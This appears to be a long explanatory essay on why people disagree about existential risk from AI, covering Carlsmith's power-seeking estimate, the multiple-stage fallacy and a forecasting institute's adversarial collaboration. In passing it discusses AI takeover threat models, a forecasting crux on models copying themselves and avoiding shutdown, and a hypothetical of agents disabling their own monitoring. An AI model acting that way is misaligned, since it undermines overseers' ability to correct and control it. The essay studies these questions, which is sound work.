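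The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but small changes in the first premise can reverse it. Suppose a careful company's system would have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe and a careless rival's would have a 25% chance. If the careful company quits and the rival is 90% likely to go ahead, the overall risk is 22.5%, so the company should stay in the race. If the rival is only 70% likely to go ahead, the risk falls to 17.5%, and the company should quit. The break-even point is 80%. The company's presence may also speed up the race and leave everyone less time for safety work, which would raise the 20%. The argument also relies on the company's own judgment that it is more careful than its rivals.

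The strength of the argument also depends on who makes it. An engineer whose employer could replace them within a month can truthfully say that resigning wouldn't stop the project, though some have resigned anyway, partly to warn the public. A large company has less claim to be replaceable, and a government that could regulate every company in its territory has even less. Yet *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), an analysis of US Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, found that belief in inevitability led Senator Richard Blumenthal to dismiss attempts to pause AI as unfeasible. He did so even though he thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away and knew that many experts wanted a pause.

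A senator can reply that Congress doesn't control China. That is a real difficulty, but it doesn't prove that an agreement is impossible, and it is a reason to seek one. If every developer goes ahead only because the others will, all of them might prefer to stop together. Katja Grace pointed out in a 2022 essay, *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI*, that people have held back other technologies, including human cloning. AI is harder to restrain than cloning because it is far more profitable and more useful to armies.

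Company leaders no longer treat the pace of AI as entirely beyond their control. In September 2026 Dario Amodei called for developers to deliberately slow the growth of AI's capabilities, and SmarterArticles reports that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the idea. Endorsing a slowdown is much easier than slowing down, but leaders who endorse one can't easily claim that it's impossible. The public seems less attached to the argument. In a poll by the AI Policy Institute and YouGov, most people rejected the view that it is "better for us to have it than them", however the pollsters worded it.

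### "Death with Dignity"

People who have spent their careers trying to prevent a catastrophe can also despair. On April Fools' Day 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky published a post on the forum LessWrong titled *MIRI announces new "Death With Dignity" strategy*. He wrote that humanity wasn't going to solve the alignment problem or even try very hard, so people should aim to help humanity die with slightly more dignity. He ended the post with a deliberately ambiguous answer to whether it was a joke, but many readers took it seriously.

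Yudkowsky wasn't telling people to give up. He defined dignity by how much a project improves humanity's odds of survival, measured on a logarithmic scale:

**dignity gained, in bits = log₂(new odds of survival ÷ old odds of survival)**

Yudkowsky measures progress by the log odds of survival, so doubling the odds counts as one bit whether the chance rises from 0.1% to 0.2% or from 50% to 67%. Someone who thinks survival is very unlikely can therefore still see their work as worthwhile. He also warned against acting as if an implausible scheme will work just because everything else seems hopeless.

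A few days later Jeffrey Ladish, who works on AI risk, objected that talk of dying would encourage people to give up. He proposed "playing to your outs", a phrase from card games that means working out which cards could still win a losing game and playing as if one of them will come. A simple calculation gives this some support. Suppose someone is 90% sure that humanity's chance of survival is 0.1%, but thinks there is a 10% chance that it is 50%. Doubling the odds of survival adds about 0.1 percentage points in the first case and 17 in the second. Weighted by probability, the second case accounts for about 95% of the expected benefit, so this person should choose work that would help if things are less hopeless than they look.

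Yudkowsky answers, in effect, that each added hopeful assumption makes a plan less likely to work. A plan that needs three independent strokes of luck, each with a 10% chance, has a 0.1% chance of working, and someone who assumes all three is no longer planning for the real world.

Other critics dispute that doom is nearly certain. Two months later, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied to another of Yudkowsky's essays. He thought many of Yudkowsky's concerns were sound, but that Yudkowsky stated his conclusions far more confidently than his arguments justified. If Christiano is right, Yudkowsky asked people in the earlier post to settle for dignity when they had a fair chance of surviving.

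Witte's model predicts that a message combining extreme danger with almost no hope will make many people avoid the subject. Some readers may have reacted that way, but Yudkowsky co-wrote a book in 2025 calling for an international ban on superintelligence.

### The fear of violence

Some people worry that apocalyptic language will push a few listeners to violence. *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* (Abrams, 2026) describes an April 2026 attack in which a man threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. The suspect had earlier told podcast reporters that AI would probably end the human race. Abrams also mentions the Zizians, a cult-like group linked to six deaths, whose leader came to see AI as a threat and violence as a way to stop it.

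Abrams wants AI leaders to be open about risks but avoid "doomerism". We can't tell from two cases how much the language contributed to the violence, since tens of millions of people have heard the same warnings and attacked nobody. A speaker who thinks extinction is likely also can't use much milder language without misleading people, but can still condemn violence and tell frightened listeners about lawful ways to help. Research on fear appeals would support this approach, although those studies didn't measure violence.

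## Good reasons to resist a persuasive argument

Most people who hear that AI may end the human race carry on as before, even if they can't say what is wrong with the argument. This may be a sensible policy for someone who has fallen for clever arguments in the past.

### When a convincing argument is weak evidence

In 2013 the blogger Scott Alexander named this policy in his essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*. When he was young he read Immanuel Velikovsky, who proposed a version of ancient history that historians reject. The book seemed obviously correct. Then he read the rebuttals, which seemed obviously correct too, and so did the rebuttals to the rebuttals. This ended when he read other cranks, whose theories seemed just as well proven but contradicted each other. Noah's Flood couldn't be a memory of both the fall of Atlantis and a change in the Earth's orbit. Alexander concluded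 that he was gullible about ancient history and decided to believe the archaeology professors.

Under Bayes' rule, readers who can't reliably tell true theories from false ones are updating correctly, rather than resisting, when a convincing argument barely changes their minds. Suppose a reader finds 90% of true but strange theories convincing, and 85% of false ones. Finding a theory convincing then has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.06, so a reader who gave the theory a 5% chance of being true should raise that to 5.3%. An expert who also finds 90% of the true theories convincing, but only 10% of the false ones, has a ratio of 9 and should go from 5% to 32%.

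Alexander applies the policy only to notoriously deceptive subjects that he knows little about. He thinks most people should apply it more widely, because otherwise any smooth talker could argue them into anything. A law student who commented on the essay gave eugenics as an example. In 1927 the US Supreme Court upheld compulsory sterilization, which had convincing legal and scientific arguments behind it at the time. Pierce Butler was the only justice to dissent, and he gave no reasons.

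Alexander admits that the policy has a drawback. People who follow strange arguments to their conclusions are more likely to become terrorists or believe in homeopathy, but only they can discover that something everyone believes is wrong.

It also gives skeptics about AI risk less support than it first seems to. Alexander could defer to archaeologists because they largely agree, but AI researchers don't, and their median answer in 2023 was 5%. Someone who can't judge the argument that AI will take over also can't judge the argument that people will stay in control, so they have good reason to stay near their starting view but no reason to be sure that the risk is negligible.

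### The record of failed predictions

Skeptics often start by assigning a low probability to AI catastrophe because so many predictions of doom have failed. Ben Landau-Taylor reviews a century of them in Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026). After the First World War, politicians and writers widely feared that new weapons would destroy civilization, and the former British prime minister Stanley Baldwin told Parliament that the next war would wipe out European civilization. Later generations expected nuclear fallout to make the Earth uninhabitable, overpopulation to cause mass starvation in the 1970s, and industry to run out of metals.

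Landau-Taylor thinks these fears spread in much the same way. Intellectuals describe something that would be fatal if it went far enough, and they are usually right. Some then vividly predict, on much weaker grounds, that it will happen within a decade or two. Activists, journalists and novelists repeat the prediction without the caveats. After 20 or 30 years most people lose interest, though nobody has refuted the original argument. Landau-Taylor sees the same leap from "possible" to "soon" in warnings about AI, but accepts that each prediction should be judged on its merits.

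Some people who worry about AI risk have a poor record of predictions. Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, points out that Yudkowsky once claimed nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010".

A base rate is how often something has happened in similar cases. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rough rule for estimating one from a run of failures. If someone starts with no idea how often a certain kind of prediction comes true, then sees n of them fail and none succeed, they should give the next one a probability of 1 ÷ (n + 2). That is about 8% after ten failures and 0.1% after 998. A skeptic could reach 998 by counting every religious prophecy of the end of the world, but would have to explain why those prophecies are similar to a claim about AI.

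Some of the failed predictions weren't simple mistakes, because a warning that makes people fix a problem will look like a false alarm afterwards. Landau-Taylor mentions that most wealthy countries required industry to clean up its pollution in the 1970s, and that manufacturers replaced the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. The predictions about a full-scale nuclear war remain untested because there hasn't been one. A list of false alarms also leaves out the dangers that people played down, such as leaded gasoline, which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares cite in their 2025 book. Shariatmadari concludes that a serial doom-monger can still be right.

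### Can survivors learn from survival?

Another reply is that people can only see predictions of extinction fail, because nobody would be left to see one come true. *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* makes this case using the "anthropic shadow", the part of possible history that nobody could have lived to observe.

*Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) illustrates the effect with a simple model. Let P be the probability that a catastrophe happened in some past period, and Q the probability that humans would survive it. By Bayes' rule, the probability that survivors will find a catastrophe in their past is:

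**PQ ÷ (1 − P + PQ)**

If P is 50% and Q is 10%, this comes to 9%. Survivors who judged the danger by how often it appeared in their history would therefore greatly underestimate it.

For some dangers, researchers can get around the problem with evidence that doesn't depend on human survival. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (2005) uses the ages of planets. If cosmic disasters often sterilized planets, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before disaster had time to strike. Earth formed fairly late, so such disasters are probably rare. The method doesn't help with AI, because it covers only disasters unrelated to human activity.

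In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, Thomas (2024) argues that the anthropic shadow doesn't bias estimates of risk in the way its proponents claim. To see why someone might doubt the bias, suppose a man thinks a six-chamber revolver is equally likely to be empty or to hold one bullet. He pulls the trigger ten times, spinning the cylinder before each pull, and survives. He could never have observed his own death, but he should still become 86% confident that the revolver is empty, because he was more likely to survive if it was.

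Whoever is right about this, the shadow applies only to extinction. If mass starvation had happened in the 1970s, billions of people would have survived to notice it. Many of the failed predictions on Landau-Taylor's list were of survivable disasters like this, so their failure still counts against similar warnings.

### Multiplying the steps

A skeptic can also think that every step of an argument is likely and still doubt the conclusion. If an argument has six steps, and each has an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all six are true is about 26% (0.8⁶). If each step has a 50% chance, it is less than 2%.

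Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, applied this method to AI in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He broke the argument into six premises about what will happen by 2070 and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones were true.

| Premise (shortened) | Probability | All premises so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand the value of power | 65% | 65% |
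| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of them seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5% |

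Carlsmith warned readers not to take his 5% estimate too seriously. When he tried low and high figures for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his best guess moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%. Someone who now considers the first two premises certain, because AI has advanced so fast, would get about 10% using his original figures for the other four.

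The method is good at showing where people disagree. When Open Philanthropy asked outside reviewers for their own figures, Daniel Kokotajlo's overall estimate was 65% and the philosopher David Thorstad's was 0.00002%. They almost agreed on the first premise, about when advanced AI will arrive (77% and 75%), so they would learn little by arguing about it. They also gave the same figure for the last premise (98%). But on the third, about how hard it is to build safe systems, Kokotajlo said 75% and Thorstad 0.1%, and on the fifth Kokotajlo said 95% and Thorstad 0.5%.

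Thorstad is familiar with the argument and still gives low figures. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad sets out five challenges to mathematical results meant to show that AI systems with many different goals would seek power.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky thinks that people who multiply steps in this way usually get too low an answer, and calls the mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* illustrates it with a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015 Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to get through to win the Republican nomination, gave him at most a 50% chance at each, and concluded that his chance of winning it was about 2%. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, compared with 75% on prediction markets.

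The main problem is that the steps may be correlated. A candidate who survives four stages is probably stronger than he looked at the start, so his chances at the fifth should go up. People find it hard to raise their estimate enough when they only imagine the earlier successes.

The same could be true of AI. Suppose there is an even chance that controlling advanced AI is hard or easy, and that each of six steps toward catastrophe is 95% likely if it is hard and 65% likely if it is easy. The chance that all six happen is then about 41%, the average of 74% in the hard case and 8% in the easy one. Each step looks 80% likely at the start, but multiplying six of these estimates gives only 26%. That is too low because each step that happens makes it more likely that control is hard. After five steps, control would very likely be hard, and the sixth step would be 91% likely.

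AI could also cause a catastrophe without all six premises being true, which is why Carlsmith treats his 5% as a lower bound. Kokotajlo's probabilities for the six premises multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate is 65%.

Third, people are reluctant to say that anything is 95% or 99% likely, so adding steps tends to lower the final probability estimate, whatever the subject. A skeptic who wants a low number can keep adding steps.

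The estimate also depends on which outcome someone breaks into steps. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares called Carlsmith's 5% estimate "much too low", partly because survival may be the outcome that needs many things to go right. If survival requires six things to go right, each with an 80% chance, humanity has a 26% chance of surviving and a 74% chance of catastrophe. The forecaster Eli Lifland raised a similar concern in *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*.

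People worried about AI risk can make the opposite mistake, as *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes. Someone who lists six routes to disaster, treats them as independent and gives each a modest-sounding 20% chance will get a 74% chance that at least one happens. But the routes may overlap, and people who are reluctant to assign a probability of 99% are also reluctant to assign 1%. Adding routes therefore raises the final probability for much the same reason that adding steps lowers it.

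Multiplying probabilities can still be valid. The calculation is correct if each figure properly assumes that the earlier steps have come true, and some outcomes do require many things to happen. Silver's single miss is weak evidence against the method, and Arbital concedes that he may have been right to give Trump a low chance in advance. Carlsmith adds that using fewer premises can hide steps that an argument depends on. As a check, he restated his own argument with three premises and again got about 5%, though he had grown used to his original figures.

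### Who studies a risk, and which arguments spread

Carlsmith had another doubt about his estimate, because the people he talked to most about AI risk were "heavily selected" for being concerned about it, and so was he.

Selection of this kind can make a field look much more worried than the evidence justifies. Suppose 10,000 people consider the same evidence about a danger, and 9,000 put the risk at 2% while 1,000 put it at 30%. The average is just under 5%. If half of the worried people and 1% of the others go to work on the problem, the field will have 590 members with an average estimate of 26%. A journalist who asks only the specialists will get a figure about five times the average for all 10,000, even though everyone is honest.

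Arguments go through a similar selection. Suppose 100 people write essays for a false claim, and each has a 5% chance of producing one that a given reader can't answer. The chance that at least one succeeds is 99.4%, and people share that one. The reader was almost certain to come across an argument they couldn't answer whether or not the claim was true, so finding one is hardly evidence for it. The same applies to essays arguing that AI is safe.

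Skeptics can also struggle to know which argument to answer. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), whose critics say their work will destroy the world, complain that people worried about AI safety have no standard argument or unifying text. A skeptic who refutes one version may then be told that the real case is in another.

Ben Garfinkel, who has written skeptically about some classic arguments for AI risk, suggested in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that the dangers people worry about most may be those that nobody has been able to rule out. Garfinkel argues that many dangers deserve perhaps a 10% credence when people first hear of them, and that closer study would probably make people less worried about nine in ten. But some dangers are harder to study. Climate scientists have tested models and records of past temperatures, while people who study AI takeover have to rely on loose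 analogies and abstract arguments. Garfinkel doesn't think this makes it irrational to worry most about the dangers that are hard to study, since they could also turn out to be worse than they look.

Selection doesn't explain all the concern about AI, however. In the AI Impacts survey, even researchers who had thought little about the subject gave a median estimate of 5%. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio became worried after decades of building the technology, against their own interests. But famous converts attract attention, and a fair count would also include any researchers who quietly became less worried.

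Specialists can also be right even if they entered their field because they already believed it mattered. Most volcanologists presumably thought volcanoes were worth studying before they began, and people who live near a volcano should still listen to them. This self-selection is a reason to give less weight to the number of specialists who agree, but it isn't evidence for or against their reasons.

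### Telling caution from closed-mindedness

Cautious and closed-minded skeptics may give the same reasons, such as the record of failed predictions, so what they do next is better evidence of which kind they are.

One of the better signs that someone is open to evidence is that they will say in advance what would change their mind, and by how much. A skeptic might say they would raise their estimate of the risk from 1% to 5% if AI agents repeatedly disabled their own monitoring without being asked. A concerned person might say they would lower theirs from 40% to 20% if far more capable systems had worked for ten years without trying to gain power. Carlsmith did something like this when he wrote that he would feel much less worried if he learned that even one of his premises was false. Writing down such a commitment makes it harder to explain the evidence away later.

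Specific doubts are a good sign too. A skeptical reviewer wrote in Lawfare that Yudkowsky and Soares's book leaves three questions open: how hard it is to align AI, whether a misaligned system would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. New evidence on any of these could change such a reviewer's estimate of the risk. Someone who says only that people have always predicted the end of the world hasn't raised a question that research could settle.

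Another sign is whether a person applies the same standard to both sides. Someone who rejects the case for AI takeover as speculative should be just as wary of a speculative case that competition between AI systems will keep everyone safe. And someone worried about AI risk who accepts a vivid scenario about 2030 shouldn't dismiss a skeptic's chain of probabilities as guesswork.

A belief is suspect when the people who hold it treat evidence against it as further proof. Benjamin Dow, who studies belief in conspiracy theories, warns about this in The Skeptic's *Don't let reasonable fear about AI's harms slip into another form of conspiracy theories* (2026). Dow argues that it is reasonable to suspect AI companies of hiding information, but that some people go on to believe the companies are deliberately destroying jobs to make everyone dependent on government payments. People who dismiss the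 risk can think the same way. Dow mentions that President Trump, without offering evidence of a plot, called warnings about rogue AI a "hoax" and attempts to restrict AI a "sick conspiracy" that would help China.

The evidence a person asks for also has to be something they could see in time to act on it. A skeptic who would be convinced only by an actual AI takeover has named what would change their mind, but that evidence would come too late to be useful. A concerned person who would be reassured only by proof that no future system could be dangerous is asking for something that no amount of safety research could provide.

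## What months of structured debate changed

In April and May 2023, 22 people who disagreed about AI risk spent eight weeks trying to work out what evidence would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute ran this as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree and what could settle it. Karger and colleagues reported that skeptics and concerned participants had already argued for four months in the institute's 2022 tournament without changing each other's minds much. Some readers blamed this on shallow discussion, or suspected that the superforecasters had never absorbed the arguments. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the more intensive second attempt in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, and the journal *Risk Analysis* published an account of it in 2025.

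### Eight weeks of argument

The 11 skeptics came from the tournament, where they had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% and explained their reasons well. Nine of them were superforecasters. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew a lot about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, had recommended or approved them.

The skeptics began by reading a series of essays on why AI might transform the world this century, and most attended question sessions with experts from DeepMind and elsewhere. Both groups debated on an online forum. Every two weeks, each person had a video call with someone from the other group, where they had to summarize each other's views. The median skeptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31.

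The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The institute defined this as extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below 1 million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. This is narrower than the usual meaning of existential risk, which also covers AI taking permanent control of the world while leaving billions of people alive.

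| | Median, start | Median, end | Average, start | Average, end | Range, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

Five skeptics raised their estimates and four lowered them, not counting one who corrected a typing error. Six concerned participants lowered theirs and none raised them, but the debate accounts for little of that change. GPT-4 had just come out, and three of the six said that governments and the public were responding to the danger better than they had expected. A fourth had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared. A fifth now thought an AI takeover was somewhat more likely to fall short of the institute's definition of catastrophe, and the sixth gave no reason.

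The median concerned participant's odds were 333 times the median skeptic's at the start and 208 times at the end. A single argument with a likelihood ratio of 1.6 would have narrowed the gap as much. There was no comparison group that made forecasts without debating, so even this small change may have had other causes.

When the institute asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the groups' median answers were still 32% and 1%, so they weren't just disagreeing about whether a few people would survive.

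### Could each side explain the other's case?

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement. The groups might have misunderstood each other, expected different things to happen by 2030, expected different things in the longer run, or disagreed about something more basic than AI.

They found moderate evidence that misunderstanding did not explain the disagreement. At the end of the project, participants listed the three best arguments on each side. Skeptics said that extinction would require many things to go wrong, that killing everyone is very hard, and that theory counts for little without real examples. When the concerned participants summarized the skeptics' case, they gave the same three points. The skeptics correctly reported that the other group feared fast progress, unsolved alignment and commercial pressure to be careless.

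Rosenberg and colleagues judged the match themselves. A stricter test would mix real skeptics' statements with imitations by concerned participants and see whether skeptics could tell them apart. Someone can also repeat an argument accurately without seeing why it convinces others, and some participants complained that the other group still misunderstood them. Even so, a person who has worked on the subject for 80 hours and can state the opposing case is familiar with it. Ignorance is therefore a poor explanation for these skeptics' views, though it may explain why some people reject the argument when they first hear it.

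### How to score a crux

Participants and staff came up with about 250 possible cruxes, and the institute turned the most promising into forecasting questions, nearly all with a deadline of 2030. For each one, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if it happened. Rosenberg and colleagues could then calculate how likely each person must think a catastrophe is if the event doesn't happen, because the numbers have to fit together:

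**overall probability = (chance of the event × probability if it happens) + (chance of no event × probability if it doesn't)**

In the report's example, a concerned person puts the risk of catastrophe at 25% and sees a 20% chance of some reassuring event. Their estimate will fall to 6.2% if the event happens and rise to 29.7% if it doesn't. On average, they should expect their estimate to stay at (0.2 × 6.2%) + (0.8 × 29.7%), or 25%. This person therefore has a small chance of becoming much less worried and a large chance of becoming slightly more worried. The two have to balance, because anyone who expected to be more worried on average after learning the outcome should be more worried already.

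The score measures how much of a person's uncertainty the answer would remove. The uncertainty in a probability p is:

**H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)**

This measure of uncertainty is zero when p is 0% or 100% and highest when p is 50%. A crux's value is the average amount by which learning its answer would reduce the person's uncertainty. In the example, that reduction is about 5%. Learning whether AI would cause a catastrophe would remove all the uncertainty, so this crux is worth about a twentieth as much. The best crux was worth 5.3% or more for at least half the concerned participants, and 9.5% or more for at least half the skeptics.

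A question about a very alarming event can still score badly if people think the event is unlikely. The median skeptic would have raised their risk estimate from 0.1% to 1.3% if AI killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. But they gave this only about a 0.2% chance, so they expected to learn almost nothing from the question.

Some popular topics scored zero for the median person in both groups, including whether American economic growth would average at least 4% a year until 2030 and whether the US government would require tests of AI systems before release. Participants had only ten minutes for most questions, and Rosenberg and colleagues think awkward wording may explain some of the zeros.

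### The best shared crux

The question that promised to bring the groups closest together was about METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities (it was then called ARC Evals). It asked whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could find ways to copy themselves without human help, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. There were 121 ways to pair one skeptic with one concerned participant, and for 49 of these pairs this was the best crux. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate it with a pair whose result was typical:

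| | Skeptic | Concerned | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of such a finding | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Probability of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Probability if METR finds these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Probability if it doesn't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Combining the pair's two estimates gives the finding a chance of about 22%. On the report's logarithmic score, the answer should close about 5% of the gap, or roughly one percentage point. (A simple weighted average of the last two gaps gives 4.5%.)

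If METR found these abilities, the two people would end up further apart because the concerned person would react more strongly. The gap should still shrink on average because METR is more likely not to find them, which would reassure the concerned person. The median skeptic would react much more than the skeptic in the table, going from 0.1% to 1%, but saw only a 1% chance that METR would find such abilities. A few concerned participants would be relieved by the finding, since it would mean the tests had caught the danger in time.

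So differences over what would happen by 2030 explain only a little of the disagreement, as far as these questions could measure. The Forecasting Research Institute points out that if one question could remove most of a large disagreement, the two sides would probably disagree less already. The institute didn't ask how people would respond to several events together, which could change their views much more than any one event.

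Both groups expected to learn a lot if people like themselves changed their minds. The skeptics' top crux was whether the median superforecaster in 2030 would put the chance of extinction at 5% or more. If so, the median skeptic would move to 1%. Among questions with a 2030 deadline, the concerned group's top crux was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates. If they did, the median concerned participant would drop to 6%, but the median skeptic wouldn't move. This was therefore the question due by 2030 that was most likely to push the groups further apart.

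The institute thinks people would follow their peers mainly because a peer's change of mind suggests important new evidence, rather than because they want to fit in, but it couldn't separate the two motives.

### Different timetables and starting points

The groups disagreed much more about the rest of the century. Both expected AI to outperform people at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 (the median probability was 90% among skeptics and 88% among the concerned). But the median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450 among skeptics and 2045 among the concerned. Skeptics expected slow progress in robotics and a long tail of important tasks that still needed people. They also saw a 20% chance that people would develop such AI but not use it widely, compared with 4% among the concerned.

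The institute then asked about a broader set of bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years. These included extinction, the loss of half the population, and average life satisfaction falling below 4 out of 10.

| Median probability of a bad outcome | Before 2100 | 2100 to 2200 | 2200 to 3023 | None by 3023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 7.6% | 12% | 20% | 70% |
| Concerned | 35% | 3% | 1% | 60% |

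Each figure is a separate median, so the rows don't add up to 100%. Rosenberg and colleagues emphasize that the groups gave similar totals, 30% and 40%, and disagreed mainly about timing. But the list combines extinction with misery that people might recover from, so the agreement is weaker than it sounds. On whether AI would deliberately cause extinction by 2100, the medians were 0.02% and 12%. Still, many of the skeptics weren't complacent. One called a 1% risk high, and another thought that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity called for the same policies as a 25% chance.

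People could agree that an event had happened and still draw opposite conclusions from it. If the world economy grew by more than 15% in a single year before 2070, ten of the 22 would become more worried about catastrophe, eight would become less worried and four wouldn't change their estimates. Some thought such growth would show that people could control powerful AI, while others thought it would show that dangerous AI was close.

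The last explanation was a difference in worldview. According to the institute, skeptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned started from what happened to other species, such as large mammals on most continents, when more intelligent humans arrived. The concerned were also more willing to trust multi-step theoretical arguments. One crux fits this account well. If most people who had thought carefully about alignment agreed on a solution that should work in theory, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop to 2%, while the median skeptic's would stay at 0.1%.

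This explanation relies more than the others on how the researchers interpreted what participants wrote. They also noticed that skeptics were better at meeting deadlines and wondered whether personality played a part, but they didn't measure it.

### What opponents say on a podcast

Koçak, Puranam and Truong looked for the sources of disagreement without bringing anyone together. In the September 2026 version of *Why They Disagree*, they analyze what guests said about AI on nearly 500 episodes of the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, released between 2018 and March 2026. Two language models did each task separately and a third combined their answers, roughly as follows:

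1. The models summarize what each guest said about the risks and effects of AI.
2. They break each summary into conclusions and the premises behind them. They label each premise as a fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or a value judgment, and add premises that the speaker seems to take for granted.
3. They pair every optimistic conclusion on a topic with every pessimistic one by a different speaker and ask whether one person could hold both.
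4. If not, they look for the premises that clash. They count a clash as a root if it would remain after the speakers had settled all the others.

This produced 1,943 conclusions, of which 209 were about existential risk. Optimists and pessimists contradicted each other in 82% of the pairs on that topic, compared with 26% of the pairs on AI and human relationships. The table compares what the speakers talked about with what they disagreed about.

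| Existential risk | Share of premises | Share of root clashes |
|---|---|---|
| Causal claims | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value judgments | 16.6% | 11.1% |

About two thirds of the underlying disagreements were about how AI affects the world and what will happen. The speakers rarely disagreed about whether a catastrophe would be bad.

Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, whose estimates of the risk are about as far apart as any, are the study's main example. LeCun says that AI will improve gradually, so people can add safeguards as they go, much as engineers made jet engines safer over decades. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. The models found seven clashes between them but only three roots:

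- whether AI will advance gradually enough for safety measures to keep up;
- whether good AI systems could stop rogue ones before the damage became permanent;
- whether the long history of countermeasures to new technologies applies to a danger that allows no second chance.

The other four clashes, including the one over jet engines and perpetual motion, all depend on the first root disagreement. Identifying it is more useful than comparing the two men's probabilities, because researchers can study how gradually AI improves. But comparing their arguments this way may also make their conclusions look more opposed than they are. Part of Yampolskiy's argument is that nobody can guarantee safety forever, and a person could accept that and still agree with LeCun that the risk is manageable.

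The method has other limits. It covers only the reasons people gave one interviewer, which may not be why they hold their beliefs. For 76% of the conclusions, the models filled in at least one unstated premise. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196, but they compared the arguments with the models' own summaries and didn't check how the models classified the clashes. The shares also count every clash equally, whether minor or decisive.

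Koçak and colleagues cite the adversarial collaboration as independent support for their finding that these disputes are more about causes and forecasts than morals, and the two studies do agree on that. However, as the researchers acknowledge, none of their five labels is specifically for disputes about what counts as good evidence. The institute thought its two groups were divided by a disagreement of this kind, over how far to trust theoretical arguments. The podcast analysis could easily miss such a disagreement or put it under another label.

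### Do other scientists change their minds?

Scientists in other fields have also tried working with their opponents, usually by designing an experiment together. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, surveyed or interviewed 29 scholars from 13 such projects. About 34% reported that they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change, and 41% gave a more complicated answer, such as that each theory held under different conditions.

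Nobody said the results had favored the other side more than their own, and five complained that their opponents hadn't moved far enough. Isch and colleagues suggest that motivated reasoning could explain this, but also that scholars whose theories did badly may have declined to take part. Everyone who replied had finished or nearly finished a project, so the survey probably makes the method look better than it is. Despite the lack of conversions, 27 of the 29 said they would do it again, nine of them with reservations.

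The participants in the AI project weren't unusually stubborn compared with these scholars. Fifteen of the 22 changed their estimates, not counting one who only fixed a typing error, though most of the changes were too small to matter to the other side. They also had less new evidence to consider, since they had mainly exchanged arguments and forecasts, while the scholars in the survey had run new studies together.

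### Bias, different priors or too little evidence?

The participants could see each other's estimates for eight weeks and still disagreed by a factor of more than 100. A theorem by Robert Aumann seems to suggest that something must have gone wrong. As *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* explains, people who reason by Bayes' rule and start from the same probabilities can't disagree if they all know each other's conclusions and know that everyone is rational.

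But the theorem assumes that people start with the same views, and these groups started with very different ones. It also assumes that people trust each other's reasoning, but most skeptics wouldn't have changed their minds even if leading alignment researchers had changed theirs. The groups could therefore have failed to converge without anyone being biased, though motives may have shaped either group's starting view or its choice of whom to trust.

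A shortage of new evidence probably explains much of why participants' views changed so little. The skeptics had already taken part in the 2022 tournament, and the institute chose them because they had put the risk below 1% there. Most of the concerned participants had worked on the subject professionally. People who know the arguments this well have little reason to change their minds when they hear them again.

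Opponents can also struggle to find a test that is both fair and important. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, a study from an adversarial collaboration on theories of consciousness, notes that a test on which every theory makes a prediction may concern only a side issue. The AI project had a similar problem because a question that both sides could settle by 2030 was unlikely to provide much evidence about 2100.

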